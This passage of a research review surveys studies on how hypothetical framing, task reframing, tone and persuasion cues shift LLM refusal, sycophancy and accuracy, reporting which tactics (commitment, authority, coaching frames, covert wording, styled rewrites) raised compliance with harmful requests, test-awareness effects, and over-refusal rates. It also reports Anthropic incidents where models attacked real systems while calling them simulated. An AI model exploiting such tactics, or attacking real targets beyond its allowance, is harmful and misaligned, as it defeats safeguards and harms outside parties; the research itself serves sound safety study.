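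Two LLM judges scored every reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers adjusted the signs so that a positive score favours the model's own side. Let a be the score when the user leans towards that side, and b the score when the user leans away from it. The study calculates two quantities:

own influence = (a + b) / 2

ask influence = (a − b) / 2

If a model always follows the user completely, it scores +4 and −4, which gives an own influence of 0 and an ask influence of 4.

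In one example, the question is whether passengers may stand up and gather in the aisle as soon as a plane lands. GPT-5.6 Terra's own choice was that they shouldn't. Its reply scored +3.5 when the user agreed with that choice and +4.0 when the user disagreed. For this pair of replies, own influence is 3.75 and ask influence is −0.25, so the user's opinion made almost no difference.

In advocacy, by contrast, all six models argued whichever side the user asked for, with an average ask influence of 3.87. They followed the user less in the hypothetical version. In the advice version, ask influence was another half point lower on average, while the models' own influence stayed about the same. A user's opinion therefore affects the answer somewhat more when the question is about someone else's decision. Pradhan and colleagues suspect this is because a real decision has higher stakes, but they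 didn't test this separately.

The models differed from each other by more than that half point. In the hypothetical version of the public-policy questions, Ministral had an ask influence of 3.04, compared with 1.41 for Grok, which tended to give its own view. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse reached no verdict in almost nine out of ten replies. All the models pushed their own views harder on moral questions than on policy questions.

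The framing also affected whether models were open about having an opinion. They stated a view as their own in 8% of hypothetical replies and 15% of advice replies. Of the hypothetical replies that criticised only the user's side, 85% did not mention that the model had a view.

To test whether the framing changed the position itself, the researchers trained probes on the three open-weight models. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, and these probes predicted whether the model's own position matched the side in the prompt. Probes trained on one framing also worked on the others. When the researchers altered the internal numbers along the direction the probes had found, two of the models reversed their hypothetical replies, but all three still argued the requested side in advocacy. The framing seems to change how much the position influences the reply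 without changing the position.

Pradhan and colleagues used one template for each framing, so their results may not hold for other wordings, and they didn't study refusals.

### When a hypothetical looks like a test

A made-up name or an unlikely scenario can suggest to a model that someone is testing it. Researchers call this test awareness or evaluation awareness, and they usually measure it by looking for remarks about tests in the model's written reasoning. The terms need not mean that the model is aware in the human sense.

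In the 2,587 pairs that Nayan and colleagues used, the made-up names raised the share of replies with remarks about tests from 1.7% to 3.9%. The share with remarks about the situation being hypothetical rose from 12.0% to 23.3%. Hard refusals fell by 5.8 points, so the extra remarks about tests could explain less than half of the fall, even if each had prevented a refusal. A more likely factor is that the model saw no real consequences. Abdelnabi and Salem quote one example of reasoning in which a model concluded that a text was safe to write because it was for a fake blog. However, a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its reply.

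The kind of test the model suspects also matters. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests that were especially likely to prompt remarks about testing. They collected 500 replies to each request and sorted the remarks by what the model thought the user was testing. A capabilities remark is about what the model can do, such as following complicated instructions, while a safety remark is about what it is willing to do, such as whether it will refuse.

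Qwen3-32B refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it contained only capabilities remarks, and 79.8% when it contained only safety remarks. These figures are correlations, so the remarks may not have caused the refusals. An especially alarming request might cause both a safety remark and a refusal.

Zhuang and Aranguri therefore ran an experiment on 52 of the requests. For each, they took a reply that didn't mention testing, replaced a sentence in its reasoning with a remark about a test, and had the model continue from there 50 times. The model refused 48.8% of the time when the remark was about a test of following complex instructions, 58.7% when it was about being tested in general, and 70.7% when it was about a test of the model's ability to refuse.

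The experiment agrees with the correlation, consistent with the paper's discussion, but one passage and a figure caption report the effects backwards. They state that the capabilities remarks reduced compliance and the safety remarks increased it. The underlying numbers are refusal rates, so "reduced" and "increased" are swapped. For example, the 12-point change for the remark about refusing is a rise in refusals from 58.7% to 70.7%. Ten of the 11 specific remarks had the expected effect compared with the general one, and the overall pattern also appeared in a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think.

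These results don't show that presenting a request as a test of ability makes refusal less likely. The 52 original replies, which didn't mention a test, had a refusal rate of 42.3%. Every inserted remark led to a higher rate, including the one about complex instructions. The experiment had no neutral remark for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from the idea of a test and how much from inserting any remark at all. Zhuang and Aranguri limit their causal claim to the difference between capabilities and safety remarks.

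Whether a model complies more or less often with a request that looks like a test seems to depend on the model and on what the test appears to measure. Abdelnabi and Salem edited the weights of three models to strengthen or weaken test awareness, then repeated the document-writing tasks. For tasks with real names, strengthening it raised QwQ's compliance from 36.2% to 56.3%, and weakening it lowered compliance to 28.8%. In Qwen3-32B, weakening test awareness raised compliance from 20.1% to 41.8%, which fits Zhuang and Aranguri's finding that Qwen3-32B refuses more when its reasoning mentions a test. However, strengthening test awareness also raised Qwen3-32B's compliance slightly, so the editing may have disturbed refusal in some other way.

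A model can also keep describing a task as a simulation despite strong evidence that it is real. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The exercise prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions during the incident. In reruns from one point in the exercise, stronger evidence raised the share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead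 about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line of text stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic had attributed the attacks to the models' apparent belief that their targets were simulated, but it now considers that claim too strong because it relied on what the models wrote about themselves. The incidents suggest that a model may keep calling a task simulated without its actions depending on that description. They are not a controlled comparison of framings, since the models had instructions to attack a target in any case and Anthropic had no matching runs in which the prompt described the systems as real. The reruns were controlled, but they varied the evidence partway through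 a task, after the model had adopted the simulation framing.

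## Does presenting a request as a different task change the answer?

Presenting a request as a different task can raise or lower refusal rates much more than calling it hypothetical does. In one experiment, two models went from refusing about a third of requests to almost none. In another, eight models went from refusing about half to 88%. But a new task usually calls for a different answer, or one that serves a different purpose, so few of these results isolate the effect of framing.

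### Coaching, campaigning and manipulation

*DeflectBench*, the set of requests for fallacious arguments, shows how large the swings can be. Each request gives the model one of 80 claims, such as that Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and asks for a reply that deflects it. Most of the prompts name one of three fallacies: whataboutism (pointing to someone else's wrongdoing), ad hominem (attacking the person) or red herring (changing the subject). The refusal rates were:

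| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User runs a political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Model is a debate coach | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User wants to manipulate an opponent | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Model chooses among the three fallacies | 0.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
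| No fallacy named | 67.5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| No fallacy named, political campaign | 72.0% | 90.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Coaching removed nearly all refusals in Claude and GPT. It could have little effect on DeepSeek and Grok, which hardly ever refused even without it. The choice of claim mattered little. Averaged over all models and prompts, each claim was refused between 19% and 30% of the time.

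The averages combine very different refusal rates for the three fallacies. Claude refused 96.5% of direct requests for an ad hominem attack and GPT refused 89.5%, but neither refused more than 15% of direct requests for the other two fallacies, so most of the drop in refusals under coaching comes from the ad hominem requests. Those prompts name a fictional opponent, which may have made refusal more likely, but the coaching version names the same person and neither model refused it.

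The coaching prompt gives the model a role, mentions students who are learning to recognise manipulation, and asks for an example of a deflection rather than a deflection itself. *DeflectBench* includes only one wording of the prompt for each fallacy, so we can't tell which of these changes matters or whether a paraphrase would work as well. Letting the model choose the fallacy also brought refusals close to zero, so an educational purpose isn't essential. Leaving the fallacy unnamed raised Claude's refusal rate and lowered GPT's.

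### Teaching examples and usable arguments

Fewer refusals did not mean more arguments in the form requested directly. The next table shows the share of coaching replies that named the fallacy, and then the share of replies to each framing that contained a fallacy without a label, disclaimer or caveat. All figures are averages over the three fallacies.

| Model | Labelled, coaching | Unflagged, direct request | Unflagged, coaching |
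|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 38% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89% | 100% | 12% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98% | 100% | 2% |

With every model, users were more likely to get an argument without a label or disclaimer by asking directly than by presenting the request as a different task. Claude almost never gave one either way. It usually complied with direct requests for whataboutism and red herrings, but added a label or disclaimer.

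Someone who wants to mislead an audience can delete the label, and the remaining text may work just as well. The judges recorded whether a fallacy was present, not how persuasive it was, so the results don't show whether models write weaker arguments for students than for campaigners. Answering the coach seems reasonable either way because the material is so mild, but such an easily removed label would be poor protection for more dangerous content.

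### Engineering and management vocabulary

Businesslike language might also make a harmful request look like ordinary work. Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, tested five open-weight models on 140 scenarios in seven subject areas and concluded that presenting harm as an engineering or optimisation problem raises compliance. The models complied with 14.7% of requests about human trafficking but 85.7% of requests to design surveillance systems. Among the labour scenarios, they complied with none of the requests about exploiting migrants but 84.4% of those about monitoring workers.

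These requests differ in much more than vocabulary. Exploiting migrants and monitoring employees are different acts with different victims and legal status, and Bugaud chose the seven areas partly because the law treats them differently. A model that judged only the seriousness of each act could produce the same pattern without responding to technical language.

The evidence on vocabulary is limited. One person sorted the prompts by type of wording after the fact and found engineering terms in 47% of them and a claim to an official role in 81%, with many prompts containing both. Each harmful request had only one wording. A controlled test would ask for the same act in different words, for instance by comparing "Call me a jerk" with "Generate a negative interpersonal assessment of this user, using the term 'jerk'." Bugaud leaves such a test to future work.

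Compliance was also much lower on the five commercial models, which Bugaud tested through GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. Average compliance ranged from 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1. Copilot adds its own instructions and filters, so the models might comply more often without it.

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) provides a better-matched comparison. It contains 270 scenarios about research misconduct, each with four versions of the improper request, from overt to covert. Across 16 models, the average refusal rate fell from 79.4% for the most overt version to 55.5%, 45.4% and 28.3% for the increasingly covert ones. Because the scenario stays the same across the four versions, differences in topic can't explain the fall.

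Discreet wording may still leave out information. In a follow-up, *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested eight models on requests that a model had rewritten one feature at a time. Refusals rose from 49% to 65% when the rewritten request spelled out the facts the user wanted to conceal. Replacing a stated aim of misleading people with an aim of improving the document had no clear effect. Refusals went from 44% to 41%, a difference within the margin of error. Only 13 prompts passed the checks for that comparison, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

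When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked the models directly whether requests were misconduct, the models correctly flagged 91% of the most covert ones, but they refused only 33% when asked to do the work. They also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless requests, so some of the 91% may reflect a general tendency to flag requests. The researchers asked for the judgement and the work in separate conversations, so the models may not have made the same judgement while complying.

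### Asking for a judgement or an explanation

Turning an instruction into a question had the largest effect in that follow-up. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% across 32 prompts when the user asked whether writing a misleading passage would be acceptable instead of telling the model to write it.

Much of the 36-point rise in refusals may come from models answering the new question correctly, so it may not mean that this framing backfires. The judge decided whether a reply refused or gave meaningful help with misconduct. If a user asks "Is this acceptable?" and the model replies "No, it would mislead your readers", the model has fully answered the question without writing a misleading passage. The judge would presumably still count that reply as a refusal.

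Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, started with borderline requests for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send. Each of six models had answered some of these requests on at least one of four tries and refused the same requests on at least one other. Jordan replaced 265 of them with requests for an explanation of the same topic and tried each new version four times. The models answered 263 of the 265 every time.

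Repetition can't account for this. Jordan calculated from the original refusal rates that about 29 of the 265 requests would have been answered all four times if the rewriting had made no difference. However, no control group used paraphrases that still asked for the usable product, so some of the improvement could come from the new wording. The rewritten requests also came from a model, and the set excluded clearly harmful prompts.

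A user who rephrases a refused request may get an answer but not what they first asked for. Suppose a model refuses to write a complaint letter but agrees to explain how such letters work. The explanation meets a legitimate request if the user wanted to understand the subject, but a user who wanted a finished letter still doesn't have one. The change from refusal to answer doesn't show that the model made a mistake in either case, because a letter and an explanation can have different effects.

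Some differences in refusal rates between tasks are harder to defend. Translating a sentence gives the user little beyond what they already have, yet *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that a small Llama model wrongly refused 36.7% of translation prompts and only 0.5% of prompts to shuffle the words of a sentence. The texts were not fully matched across tasks, so the task may not explain the whole gap. The model's internal activations also formed separate clusters for different tasks.

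### Reading more into a user's distress

Reframing a request can also change the kind of help a model offers when refusal isn't at issue. In *Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions*, Bedoui, Greene and Cherkaoui (2026) gave seven small open models 653 messages about mild, ambiguous distress. Each message had a plain version and five other versions.

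The researchers measured how much the model read into the user's state. A restrained reply offers support and keeps to what the user said. An interpretive reply infers emotional problems the user didn't mention, and in extreme cases comes close to a diagnosis. The researchers estimated how each framing changed the odds of an interpretive reply compared with the plain message. A coefficient of b in their model multiplies the odds by e^b.

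| Framing | What the sample prompt does | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Turns the message into a note about a patient | 1.809 | 6.1 |
| Epistemic | Says the user is trying to understand why they feel this way | 1.122 | 3.1 |
| Role | Says the user wants psychologically informed guidance | 1.019 | 2.8 |
| Liability | Adds a worry about relationships and daily life | 0.776 | 2.2 |
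| Institutional | Mentions a mental health support setting | 0.029 | 1.03 |

The institutional effect was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.534). Its standard error of 0.046 gives a 95% range of roughly 0.94 to 1.13 for the multiplier. This is an average, so individual models may have reacted more strongly.

The documentation effect was large, but its exact size is uncertain. In the appendix, interpretive replies from Gemma-9B rise from 35% to 96%, while the main text gives 63% for the same framing. The documentation rates are also described as lower in one sentence of the main text, which contradicts the coefficient and both the 63% and 96% figures.

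Judging by the sample prompts, the four framings that affected the replies also changed the request. Someone who says they are trying to understand why they feel unsettled is inviting an interpretation. A note that begins "Patient reports" sounds like it comes from a professional, who might also want one. The liability version adds a new concern. The institutional version adds only a setting, and the replies stayed much the same. More interpretation could be unwelcome or harmful to a distressed user, but the study didn't measure whether the replies helped.

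### Imitating examples or consulting them

An experiment can keep the text identical and change only what the model is supposed to do with it. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight pieces of reckless advice about finance or extreme sports into a prompt, followed by a question, usually on another subject. One version presented the advice as an assistant's replies in sample conversations, with space for the next reply. The other presented it as excerpts from documents to consult.

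An LLM judge decided whether the new answer was misaligned, which again is a different outcome from refusal. Advising a lonely person who has moved abroad to cut off their existing friends, for example, counted as misaligned. With the financial examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after sample conversations and 0.6% after documents. With the sports examples, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. People who labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which condition each came from found a similar gap.

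Liu and colleagues then crossed two factors, using 35 questions unrelated to the advice. The documents were either harmful or safe, with matching lengths, and the prompt either presented them neutrally or told the model to continue in the same manner. These are the shares of misaligned answers:

| Documents | Instruction | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Neutral | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Harmful | Imitate | 54.3% | 54.3% |
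| Safe | Neutral | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Safe | Imitate | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For finance, the instruction to imitate raised the rate by 54.3 points when the documents were harmful and did not change it when they were safe. Without the instruction, harmful documents had almost no effect.

The source of the text affected some models' answers. Gemini followed the instruction to imitate the bad advice about as often when it came from a tool as when it appeared in earlier assistant messages. Grok 4.1 imitated the assistant messages in 35.2% of finance answers and 19.0% of sports answers, but imitated the tool output in fewer than 2%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap between sample conversations and documents. For Gemini, a system message that marked the examples as untrusted evidence reduced misaligned answers from 40–56% to zero, even though the user's message still asked for imitation.

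Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions give the model different tasks. If the eight examples had been cheerful answers in rhyme, a model should rhyme when told to continue in the same manner, but not when told to consult them for facts. Gemini's sensitivity to the task would be useful in that case, but Gemini was wrong to imitate the examples when they were harmful.

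## Do tone and social cues change the answer?

A user can change the tone or social cues of a request without changing its content or purpose, for instance by pleading, flattering the model or mentioning an expert. Such changes make some models refuse less often, but the same cue may have no effect on another model, or the opposite effect. They can also sway the opinions a model gives, but ordinary politeness makes little difference to whether it answers factual questions correctly.

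### Seven principles of persuasion

The best-known experiments come from the Wharton School. Meincke and colleagues, including the psychologist Robert Cialdini, tested seven principles of persuasion that Cialdini had described in people. In their 2025 pilot, they asked GPT-4o mini either to call the user a jerk or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each principle, they wrote a treatment prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran 1,000 conversations for each of the 28 combinations of principle, request and prompt type.

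Average compliance rose from 33% with the control prompts to 72% with the treatment prompts. The table describes the prompts for the insult and gives the change in compliance for both requests.

| Principle | Control prompt | Treatment prompt | Insult | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Someone who knows nothing about AI said the model would help | A famous AI developer said so | 32% to 72% | 5% to 95% |
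| Commitment | The bare request | The model has just given a milder insult | 19% to 100% | 1% to 100% |
| Liking | The user praises humans | The user praises the model | 28% to 50% | 100% to 100% |
| Reciprocity | The user spent a little time helping the model | The user spent all their time on it | 12% to 23% | 85% to 92% |
| Scarcity | The model has unlimited time | The model has 60 seconds | 13% to 85% | 48% to 77% |
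| Social proof | 8% of other models agreed | 92% of other models agreed | 90% to 96% | 1% to 18% |
| Unity | Few people understand the user | The model does, like family | 2% to 47% | 30% to 54% |

Compliance with the control prompts for the drug ranged from under 1% to almost 100%, although they all asked for the same information. Details meant to be neutral evidently changed the answer as much as the principles did.

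A user would naturally compare these prompts with the bare request, which got the insult 19% of the time. The reciprocity prompt beat that rate by only 4 points. The unity prompt beat it by 28 points, rather than the 44 points by which it beat its own control, because that control got the insult less often than the bare request did. The control opened by saying that few people understand the user, and in Meincke and colleagues' sample reply the model responded with concern. These comparisons are rough because several of the prompts also told the model that the user wouldn't mind the insult, and the bare request didn't.

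The average effect fell from 39 points to 28 when the researchers added three other insults and two other drugs. Commitment was still the most dependable principle, but the order of the rest changed. In a small trial with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance only about half the time. In the other cases, GPT-4o nearly always complied or nearly always refused, with or without the principles.

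### Three reasoning models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, ran a stricter test on three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), all of which reasoned about the request before answering. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. The test covered seven principles and two prompt types, with 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

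An LLM judge rated each reply as no, partial or full compliance, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two people. With partial compliance included, the average compliance rate rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

| Principle | Control | Treatment | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
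| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Compliance rose for all seven principles on all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. Few other framings have had such a consistent effect on models from different companies.

The 16-point average, however, comes from borderline requests. The researchers tried out many substances and picked six for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for requests that a model always refuses.

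The success rates of the control prompts also ranged from 19% to 57%. That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect, so the choice of control again matters a great deal. In the published examples, the control for commitment is the plain question. If all the commitment controls had that form, the plain question succeeded 47% of the time, more often than the treatment prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity.

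The examples for unity suggest why. Both versions place the question in an imagined scene, where it comes from a stranger in the control and a relative in the treatment. Compliance with the stranger was about half the rate for the plain question, while compliance with the relative was roughly equal to that rate. The experiment shows that the family tie matters within the scene, but a user who adds both the scene and the relative may gain nothing.

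Some differences were also much larger than the average. For one of the substances, changing the stranger to a relative raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*.

Obvious persuasion tactics can backfire on newer models. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, that compliance rates "plummet" when a model detects an attempt at persuasion. The model's reasoning might include a line like "The user is trying to butter me up". The researchers therefore had to make some cues less conspicuous, and a user's first attempt at flattery or urgency may well be less effective than the researchers' prompts.

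Authority had a much weaker effect in a study of medical decisions. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models multiple-choice questions about hospital cases in which someone asks for something unsafe, such as proceeding without a patient's consent. They wrote three paraphrases of each kind of social pressure and collected about 10 million answers. The models chose an unsafe option 14.3% of the time under neutral wording and 16.0% when a superior gave the order. A short reminder to check with someone if an option seemed unsafe lowered the rate under a superior's order to 9.6%.

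The exact rates are uncertain because the paper's overall rate without the reminder, 16.6%, is higher than the rate for any of the conditions it should average. The format may also explain some of the contrast with Wharton. The model picked from four listed options, two of them safe, so it had an easy alternative to obeying, and every version of the case already contained the unsafe request.

### Emotional and polite styles

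In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) tested tone more broadly. They took 512 harmful prompts from three collections and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each in eleven styles, including polite, curious, fearful, flattering and threatening. They also made simpler versions by inserting the prompts into fixed templates. None of the styles imitated a model's own prose.

They report that style raised the success rate by up to 57 points across 16 models. These are some of the results for the HarmBench prompts, including a test in which GPT-4.1 rewrote the styled prompts in neutral language before the model received them:

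| Model | Original wording | Styled rewrites | Styled, then neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 64.5% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.5% | 63.0% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4 | 14.0% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0% | 28.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.5% | 7.0% | 3.0% |

The effect varied as much between prompt collections as between models. On prompts from MultiJail, styled rewrites raised Grok 4's rate from 9.6% to 39.1%. On prompts from JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks people shared online, the rate went from 9.0% to 9.6%.

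The figures for styled prompts seem to count a request as successful if any of its eleven styled versions worked. Averaged over the 16 models, the styled rewrites of HarmBench succeeded 36% of the time, but the best single style succeeded only 13.8% of the time, and an average across styles couldn't be higher than the best one. The comparison is therefore unfair, because it sets one attempt in the original wording against eleven attempts in other wordings.

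Single styles look much less effective. The original HarmBench prompts succeeded 10.4% of the time on average. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate styles did better, at 12% to 14%. Polite wording succeeded 7.8% of the time, flattery 7.3% and threats 2.8%. If these rates cover the same models and prompts, eight of the eleven styles lowered the chance of an answer.

Neutral rewriting lowered the success rate of styled prompts for every model on every collection. Panda and Rai take this as evidence that the style itself was responsible. But on the JailbreakHub prompts, all 16 models also complied less often with the neutralised versions than with the originals, which had no added style. Llama 3.3 70B complied with 59.6% of the originals and 14.6% of the neutralised versions. GPT-4.1 probably removed the jailbreaks themselves along with the tone. That may make neutral rewriting a better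 safeguard, but it also means we can't tell from the drop how much of the effect came from style.

### Formal and colloquial Bengali

Most people don't plead with a chatbot or threaten it, but everyone writes in some register. Bengali is a useful language for studying this, because its speakers use clearly different varieties for newspapers and for messages to friends. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, built a set of 879 prompts about harms that are familiar in Bangladesh, in two English and three Bengali versions, and tested 18 models on them. An LLM judge labelled the replies:

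| Version | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
|---|---|---|
| English, direct question | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, from a researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Bengali, newspaper style | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Bengali, from an official body | 55.7% | 14.0% |
| Bengali, casual message | 45.8% | 7.7% |

Formal newspaper Bengali led to harmful replies about 17 percentage points more often than casual Bengali. Fully harmful replies accounted for only 6 of those points, and partially harmful replies accounted for the rest. The newspaper style produced more harmful replies overall than the direct English question, but fewer fully harmful ones.

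The formal and casual prompts also implied different reasons for asking. The formal prompts read like part of a news investigation, and the casual ones like a plea for help from someone of the same age or in an emergency. One of the researchers read 200 of the harmful replies to formal prompts and found that 194 were written as newspaper articles, often with an invented byline. Formal grammar may have contributed, but a model responding to an apparent request for a news report also has a different task. To separate the effects of tone and task, a study would need casual requests for news reports and formal pleas for help.

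Partial help is also hard to distinguish from harmful help. Two people who labelled 300 of the replies agreed only moderately on whether a reply was unsafe, and much less on the finer categories. The benchmark has no harmless prompts, so it can't rule out that formal Bengali makes models more forthcoming in general.

### Asking for something larger first

In the door-in-the-face technique, a well-known sales tactic, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. It has a small but fairly dependable effect on people. In August 2026, Jordan tried it on nine models with 60 questions, each asking for one negative opinion about a type of institution.

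In a mild example, the small request might be to name the most overrated museum, and the large one to rank every museum, declare the ranking objectively correct, and call anyone who disagrees a fool. Jordan compared making the small request directly, making it after the large request (which the model nearly always declined), and making it after the model had answered a harmless factual question on the same topic. The table gives the share of small requests that each model answered.

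| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
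| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique worked on four Claude models, made no clear difference to two models, and backfired on three. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about equally often when asked directly, but the larger request raised Claude's rate by 36.5 points and lowered Gemini's by 23.

Making a larger request first also failed on the borderline requests from Jordan's rewriting experiment, most of which asked for something usable. No model became significantly more likely to answer, and Claude Opus 5 became 13.3 points less likely to.

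Starting with a harmless question lowered compliance in all nine models. This seems to conflict with the Wharton study, where the commitment technique, which also starts with an easier request, strongly increased compliance. In GPT-5 mini, which both studies tested, commitment doubled compliance from 32.7% to 65.8%, whereas Jordan's factual question cut it from 46.0% to 11.5%. The likely reason is that the Wharton prompts first had the model do a milder version of the same thing, while Jordan's only had it discuss the topic.

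### Opinions, beliefs and a casual friend

Tone and social cues can also affect answers that a model is willing to give. For *Ask Don't Tell*, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote yes/no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each question into statements such as "I believe..." or "I am convinced...". Two LLM judges scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for sycophancy.

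The models showed almost no sycophancy when users asked questions, and their sycophancy scores were 24 points higher when users made statements. Sycophancy rose with the user's certainty and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the two newer models.

Part of the gap follows from the design, because a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with. The difference between a belief and a conviction is more informative, since both state an opinion but with different certainty. The scores also depended heavily on the judge, so the order of the wordings is more reliable than the exact gap.

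The researchers reduced sycophancy by having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it, which worked considerably better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Among the six models tested in *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), instructions like that sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Shared identity also matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares 21 ways of presenting the user's opinion on questions with a correct answer. Models agreed most readily when the user presented the opinion as shared with the model, as in "we think". An opinion attributed to another AI had the least influence. Meincke and Shapiro found something similar when studying refusals. A survey of people made a model more likely to comply, but a survey of AIs did not.

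Casual, friendly framing made a small model much more likely to agree with users on some trivial subjects. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama 3 8B with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. For example, one user might say that cats are better than dogs, and another that dogs are better than cats. When the prompt cast the model as a friend in a casual conversation, it tended to agree with both sides on seven of the topics, including tea versus coffee and summer versus winter. On those seven, it agreed with the user 93% of the time, compared with 5% under neutral wording and 2% when cast as an expert.

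The casual prompt set a friendly tone, asked for a genuine opinion instead of a balanced analysis, and introduced the user's view with "I think". The neutral prompt did none of these, so any of them could have contributed to the 88-point gap. Buchan also selected the seven topics because the model agreed with both sides in the casual version, which guaranteed a high starting figure. Even with the casual prompt, the model agreed with plainly false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, less than 6% of the time.

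### Politeness and accuracy

In *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), GPT-4o scored 84.8% on 50 multiple-choice questions when the prompts were very rude and 80.8% when they were very polite, a difference of two questions. Many users believe that a model works harder for people who say please, but this result gives some support to others who believe it works harder for people who are rude.

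When Dobariya and Kumar repeated their test in February 2026, the gap between rude and polite prompts nearly vanished. GPT-4o averaged 82.6% with very rude prompts and 82.2% with very polite ones over ten runs. Their paper, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), also tested four models on 570 questions from 57 subjects, using seven tones that ranged from gushing praise to threats to destroy the model.

| Model | Best tone | Worst tone | Spread in points |
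|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening, 90.7% | Neutral, 89.4% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | Neutral, 81.3% | Threatening, 79.3% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | Neutral, 82.4% | Threatening, 71.2% | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite, 73.0% | Flattering, 60.5% | 12.5 |

No tone was best for all four models. Threats ranked first on one and last on two. The two large spreads come from small, cheap models and mostly reflect the extreme tones. Ordinary politeness made much less difference. Adding a phrase such as "please answer" changed accuracy by −1.3 to +2.1 points compared with neutral wording.

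Other tests give similar results. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored between 88.5% and 88.7% with polite, very polite and flattering prompts. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs with the very polite prompts alone, which was about two points. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) covers models from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families. The models did slightly worse with very rude prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons, but few of the differences were statistically significant, and none were for Gemini. In *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara rated the quality of 22,500 replies to prompts in three languages and found that the effect of politeness depended on both the language and the model.

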